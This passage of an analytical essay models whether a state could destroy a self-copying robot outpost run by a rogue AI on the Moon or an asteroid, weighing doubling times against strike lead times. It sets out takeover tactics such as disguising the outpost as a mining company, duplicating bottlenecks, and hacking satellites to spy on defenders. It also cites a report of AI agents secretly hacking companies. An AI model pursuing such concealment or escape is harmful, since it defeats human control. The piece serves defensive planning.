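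A factory with full closure still takes in sunlight and soil from its surroundings, so another objection, raised at a workshop in 1980, does not apply to it. The objection is that a truly isolated system could not copy itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics, which is correct.

Lack of room could also slow growth. Two members of the summer study pointed out that when factories are packed side by side on flat ground, eventually only those at the edge have room to add neighbours, so growth follows the square of time instead of an exponential. Freitas and Zachary reply that roads and specialised areas can keep the inner factories supplied and working. They are probably right for the first thousands of tonnes, when the outpost is still small compared with the ground around it.

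Earlier writers on space industry had doubts about its cost. According to Metzger and colleagues, the physicist Gerard O'Neill estimated in the 1980s that a colony in orbit would need over 10,000 people to pay its way. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin argued that growing food would take too much energy and that the Moon lacked essential elements. Metzger and colleagues answer that robots need no food and that the Moon's polar ice supplies the elements, but neither reply shows that robots can do the work.

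On that point, experience has supported the sceptics. In 1981 Freitas and Zachary sought a design that two decades of dedicated research could make possible. They were encouraged by a Japanese plant, announced the year before, where robots would build other robots under about 100 supervisors. Factory robots have built other robots since then, but from motors, bearings and chips supplied by other companies. Forty-five years later, nobody has demonstrated a factory that makes all its own parts, even on Earth, where air is readily available and technicians can easily reach a jammed machine.

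Metzger and colleagues reasonably answer that the necessary technology has improved without a dedicated programme. The 1980 design had 4.4 tonnes of mining robots, while their first set has excavators weighing about 0.35 tonnes without electronics, based on machines that engineers had built and tested. The missing piece was a robot clever enough to repair and reorganise a factory by itself. A rogue AI able to set up an outpost would presumably provide that intelligence, so the labour objection is weakest in that scenario. Intelligence would help less with worn bearings, slow printers and the two-week lunar night.

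## Setting the lead time against the growth of an outpost

An outpost keeps building while the state prepares its strike. By the growth law, with d again the doubling time, its mass rises over a lead time T by a factor of

**2^(T/d)**

The table shows this for five of the lead times above. The doubling times of 5.4, 2 and 1 years match published estimates for lunar industry, and one month represents the much faster growth that some writers expect eventually.

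| Mission | Lead time | Doubles every 5.4 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored vehicle, Moon | 3 months | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Crash build, Moon | 18 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 260,000 |
| Crash build, easy near-Earth asteroid | 31 months | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6 | 2 billion |
| Normal build, Moon | 64 months | 2.0 | 6.3 | 40 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Normal build, Bennu | 91 months | 2.6 | 14 | 190 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

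If the outpost doubles every 5.4 years, it has less than three times as much equipment when even the slowest mission arrives as it had on the day of the decision. If it doubles every year, it has 190 times as much. If the 31-month mission takes three years to build instead of 18 months, its lead time is 49 months, and an outpost that doubles yearly grows 17-fold in that time.

The figures in the last column soon become physically impossible. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every month would use up all of Bennu, about 73 million tonnes, in less than 20 months, and by month 91 it would outweigh the Sun.

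The idea of such fast growth comes mainly from a comparison with living things in Davidson and Hadshar's note. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same comparison. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. Their scenario ends with machines that assemble products atom by atom, which nobody knows how to build. Nothing made or landed beyond Earth so far supports a doubling time of weeks.

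Energy use sets a rough lower limit on how quickly a factory can double. A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion argued that the note underestimated this time for a solar-powered factory. The 1980 lunar seed would have drawn 17 watts per kilogram of its mass. It needed 150 kWh to make a kilogram of product, so it would have taken about a year to make its own mass. At the 16 kWh per kilogram in Metzger's design, it would have taken 39 days. Energy alone therefore doesn't rule out a doubling time of weeks, but every machine in the factory would also have to work about nine times faster than in the 1980 design.

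A one-year doubling time has somewhat better support, but only for an economy on Earth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* has the same method and result, so the two are probably one estimate.

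### The break-even condition

The outpost also grows before the state decides to strike. Let H, the detection delay, be the time from the day the seed starts work to the day of the decision. Let M∗ be the size at which the planned salvo no longer suffices, with M₀ the mass of the seed as before. The strike arrives in time if

**H + T < d × log₂(M∗ / M₀)**

The logarithm is the number of times the outpost can double before it outgrows the salvo.

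M∗ depends on how much equipment one hit destroys, which no test has measured. We can guess from the 1980 design, which put 100 tonnes in a disc 120 metres across. Freitas and Merkle note that the factory would stay circular as it grew to a planned final size. An 8-tonne load of 10 kg blocks, spread as thickly as the Starship load described earlier, would cover a circle about 113 metres across. That suggests one hit for every 100 tonnes of outpost, if the machines stand on the surface.

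For the lunar example, suppose that a 100-tonne seed outpost doubles in mass every year, the state takes 6 months to notice it and decide, and a crash programme delivers a salvo 24 months later. The salvo scores eight hits, enough for an outpost of 800 tonnes. The outpost would reach that size after three doublings, or 36 months. The salvo arrives after 30 months, when the outpost weighs about 570 tonnes, so the state has 6 months to spare.

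Assuming eight hits is generous. If half of the vehicles fail, the state has to send about sixteen to get that many, and SpaceX has never flown more than five Falcon Heavies in a year.

The same salvo would arrive too late to destroy an outpost on an asteroid. The state might need 12 months to notice the outpost, because no mapping spacecraft is overhead, and vehicles built in a crash programme take another 31. By then the outpost weighs about 1,200 tonnes, 1.5 times what the salvo can destroy. If the lead time after detection is 49 months, which is more realistic, the outpost weighs 3,400 tonnes, and if it is 91 months, 38,000 tonnes. Missing a launch window could add 30 months, the gap between two launches in NASA's 2024 exercise, which would multiply the outpost's mass by nearly six.

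Working the condition backwards gives the doubling time at which each mission fails, again with a 100-tonne seed and eight hits.

| Mission | Detection delay plus lead time | Fails if the outpost doubles faster than every |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, stored vehicles | 6 + 3 months | 3 months |
| Moon, crash build | 6 + 24 months | 10 months |
| Moon, normal build | 6 + 64 months | 23 months |
| Easy asteroid, stored vehicles | 12 + 14 months | 9 months |
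| Easy asteroid, crash build | 12 + 31 months | 14 months |
| Bennu, normal build | 12 + 91 months | 34 months |

The published estimates for lunar industry range from eight months to 5.4 years. Every mission in the table succeeds if the figure is 5.4 years, but only the stored vehicles to the Moon succeed if it is eight months.

The next table changes one input of the lunar example at a time. The margin is how many months early the salvo arrives, and a minus sign means it arrives late. With no change, the margin is 6 months.

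| Input | Value in the example | Margin if halved | Margin if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 12 months | −12 | +42 |
| Lead time | 24 months | +18 | −18 |
| Mass the salvo can destroy | 800 t | −6 | +18 |
| Mass of the seed | 100 t | +18 | −6 |
| Detection delay | 6 months | +9 | 0 |

The doubling time affects the answer most, because it multiplies the whole right-hand side of the condition. It is also the input that a state knows least about and can control least. The lead time has the second-largest effect, and a government can shorten it by spending money in advance.

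The detection delay matters least in this example only because it is short, at six months. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum essay on competition for resources in space, argues that someone could pose as an ordinary asteroid-mining company for years. Solar collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible to telescopes on Earth when edge-on, and the Sun's glare would hide work on asteroids on its far side. The essay gives such a disguise only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long. But if it worked for three years, the outpost in the example would reach 800 tonnes before the state ordered anything.

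Closer supervision doesn't guarantee early warning either. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes in the newsletter *Import AI 471* how hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked in secret on the company's infrastructure. They went on to hack OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Excavators are harder to hide than messages between programs, but OpenAI could also observe its agents much more closely than any telescope can observe an asteroid.

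### The planning trap

A mission sized for the outpost on the day of the decision will be too small when it arrives, because the outpost will have grown. In the asteroid example, the outpost weighs 200 tonnes at the time of the decision, so two hits would destroy it. If each vehicle has a 50% chance of hitting, eight vehicles give a 96% chance of at least two hits, so a planner might order eight.

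The salvo arrives 31 months later, when the outpost has a mass of 1,200 tonnes. Four of its weapons probably hit, destroying about 400 tonnes. The outpost grows back to 1,200 tonnes in seven months, while a replacement salvo takes years.

To avoid this, planners have to size the salvo for the outpost they expect on arrival. If one hit destroys m tonnes and each vehicle hits with probability p, the average number of vehicles needed is

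**n = M₀ × 2^((H + T)/d) / (m × p)**

That gives 24 here. To keep the same 96% confidence as before, the state needs 33 vehicles, about four times as many as the planner ordered.

The longer the lead time, the more an error in the doubling time distorts the forecast. Suppose planners think the outpost doubles every two years when it doubles every year. With a 31-month lead time, they expect about 490 tonnes and find 1,200. With 91 months, they expect 2,800 and find 38,000, so the salvo is too small by a factor of nearly 14. A state with a long lead time would need to measure the outpost's growth several times before fixing the size of the salvo, although the measurements take time. It could order the vehicles in batches, starting with the number it is sure to need and adding to the order as it learns more.

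Ordering more vehicles can also lengthen the lead time. SpaceX's fastest pace for Falcon Heavy so far is one launch every 32 days. At that rate, 33 launches would take 34 months, during which an outpost that doubles yearly would grow another sevenfold. A salvo sized for the outpost at the first launch would be far too small by the last. Putting several vehicles on each rocket, or using Starships to carry vehicles fitted with their own departure stages, would shorten the launch period.

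On the Moon, where launch windows come every month, the state could send a steady stream of vehicles instead of a salvo. If one rocket left every 32 days and half of the vehicles hit, they would destroy about 570 tonnes a year. An outpost that doubles yearly grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year, so above about 820 tonnes it would grow faster than the stream could destroy it. A steady stream is impossible against an asteroid with a launch window only every few years.

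A nuclear device would raise M∗. Suppose one device wrecked everything on the surface within 1.2 km. At the 1980 factory's density, that circle would hold 40,000 tonnes, and a 100-tonne seed that doubled yearly would take over eight and a half years to reach that mass. Even an interceptor built at the normal pace could get to the Moon in that time, if the warhead and approvals were ready. Machines under enough rock would survive, and the state would still have to plan for the size the outpost would have when the device arrived.

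### Objections to the comparison

An outpost does not necessarily become harder to disable as it gains mass, because much of what it adds could be solar cells and piles of refined metal, which do nothing to protect it. A factory with a single refinery stops when the refinery stops, so one accurate hit might do the same damage at 800 tonnes as at 100. This makes an early strike more promising than the tables suggest, provided that the state can find the refinery.

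The advantage shrinks as the outpost copies itself. If each doubling adds complete new factories, as in the simple version of the 1980 plan, there are eight refineries after three doublings, and the state again needs one hit for every 100 tonnes. A capable AI expecting an attack would probably duplicate its bottlenecks first. It could also put new mass into shelters or weapons, which would make the outpost's resistance grow faster than its mass. The tables leave out both effects because nobody has a basis for estimating them.

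If an outpost imports parts, a government could order launch companies to stop deliveries long before it had an interceptor. How soon the outpost would be affected depends on its closure, the share of its own parts that it can make. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Pineda, who was designing a self-copying lunar factory and aimed for 99% closure by weight.

An outpost of that kind with a 100-tonne seed and 10 tonnes of spare parts would stop growing at about 1,100 tonnes. A salvo of eleven hits would then be enough however long the lead time, so cutting off an outpost's supplies works well with a slow strike.

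The builders can prepare for an embargo by stockpiling chips and other light parts. The embargo also works only if every country with suitable rockets joins. An outpost that has stopped growing may still have enough machines to build a weapon, so the state would eventually have to strike the outpost or tolerate it.

**Advanced AI could speed up the state as well.** If the state's capacity to build strike vehicles doubles every e years from the time the seed lands, the salvo grows along with its target. The break-even condition still holds, but with d replaced by

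**1 / (1/d − 1/e)**

If an outpost doubles every year and the capacity of a state it faces doubles every two, the outpost gains on the salvo only as fast as it would by doubling every two years against a salvo of fixed size. If both double at the same rate, it never gains. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argued similarly that anyone with the technology for self-copying industry in space would also have it on Earth, where rival powers would hurry to use it.

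AI would shorten some parts of a mission more than others. In its essay, Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics, computing and simulation far more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. It would therefore help more with guidance software, which caused most of the trouble in past crash programmes, than with vacuum tests, and it could not shorten the wait for an asteroid to reach a better position. Even a modest gain could be enough. In the asteroid example, cutting the build from 18 months to 9 would let the salvo arrive after 34 months, two months before the outpost outgrew it.

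The outpost may not stay in one place. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposal in which each lunar factory packs a finished copy of itself into an iron casing and fires it to a new site from a railgun, an electromagnetic launcher. In a mathematical model, the factories end up spread evenly over the Moon, and they reach that even spread sooner if the gun is inaccurate. An outpost on Bennu might have to move because it ran out of surface. A single layer of machines covering Bennu, with the same mass per unit area as the 1980 factory, would weigh about 6,900 tonnes, so after six doublings the outpost would have to dig down, stack its machines or leave.

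Spreading doesn't greatly change the number of hits needed for each tonne, but the state has to locate every site, and one that it misses can replace the rest. If a strike leaves a fraction f of the outpost working, the time the state gains is

**d × log₂(1/f)**

If an outpost doubles in size every year, destroying 90% of it sets it back 40 months, and destroying 99% sets it back 80. Forty months is enough time for another crash-built mission to an easily reached asteroid. But a state that needs 91 months to repeat a strike on Bennu would not have enough time even after destroying 99%. A lunar outpost could also send a seed to the main belt, so the case for hitting it before it can launch anything is stronger than its size alone would suggest.

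An AI running an outpost might have help on Earth that could see the preparations. *AI takeover using space assets* considers what a superintelligent AI could do with hundreds of hacked commercial satellites. It could combine optical, radar and radio data to reveal activity that people believe is secret. The best commercial pictures show details 30 cm across, and radar satellites can detect construction through cloud, so a row of heavy rockets would be easy to find. According to the paper, hardened military satellites are out of reach, and the AI would probably gain only temporary control in limited areas because systems on the ground can adapt. Even temporary control is enough to warn an outpost, which could use two or three years of notice to move or dig in.

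Rival states would see the rockets too. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* discusses the old worry that a state able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The idea was named "Ivan's Hammer" in the Cold War, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made it widely known in the 1990s. A fleet of 33 interceptors would raise that fear more than a single DART. If the state kept them in Earth orbit, rivals might also take them for a missile shield. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a power that expects its opponent to gain an effective shield may feel pressure to strike first.

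The state could reassure its rivals by sharing the plan and building the fleet with them, presented as planetary defence. But each extra participant makes it more likely that the outpost will learn of the plan. A state would probably still share it, since a war on Earth would be worse than a strike on a prepared outpost.

### Whether defenders have to be in space already

Some writers conclude that the defenders have to move first. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues, as a general rule, that if gathering resources can produce a decisive weapon, defensive AI must control enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the remaining resources. The post lists three policies that this might support: a pause in AI development; a "pivotal act", a single decisive step in which the first safe superintelligence stops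 dangerous rivals from appearing; and placing defensive AI in the hands of organisations that intend to occupy space.

The essay on three stages of competition reaches a similar conclusion by looking at cost. It estimates that a company that launches solar collectors and uses their power to make more from asteroids would increase its collector area about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. A rival starting four years late would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion instead of $500 million. An 80-fold rise in four years implies a doubling time of under eight months, at the fast end of the estimates for the Moon. The writer calls the essay's construction times a subjective opinion and has not published the model behind them.

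Sceptics reply that the early stages take too long to go unnoticed. A commenter on the same essay compared the gap between today's research on space resources and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which could hardly be secret. Even fast growth would start slowly. In one plan that the essay cites, machines take Mercury apart over 31 years and mine 99% of the material in the last four. For most of that time, the target would be small and there would be plenty of time to reach it.

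The state of space-mining technology in 2026 also favours the sceptics. Clark summarises a paper by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions that divides space mining into six stages, from prospecting by telescope to building with refined material. Much of the hardware is in development, but the robots lack data to learn from. Simulators for work in microgravity are poor, and tests on Earth seldom reproduce vacuum, radiation, extreme temperatures and the behaviour of loose soil together. Clark expects AI to overcome such problems fairly soon, and guesses that AI-run companies might be mining asteroids by 2033. A state that ordered an interceptor like HAMMER at the end of 2026 would have it in early 2032, so there is time to build one even if his guess is right, but only if a state orders it before an outpost exists.

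The two camps differ mainly over how quickly an outpost can double in size. With eight hits available, stored vehicles reach a lunar outpost in time if it takes at least three months to double. A state then needs only stored interceptors and rockets to launch them, which is far less than an industry in space. If an outpost could double in weeks, no vehicle launched from Earth would arrive soon enough, and the defenders would need something already in place and growing as fast.

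The defenders could lose even to slow growth in one case, if a rogue AI took over a 1,000-tonne lunar factory that a company had already built. The outpost would be too big for an eight-hit salvo from its first day, though an embargo on parts might still stop its growth.
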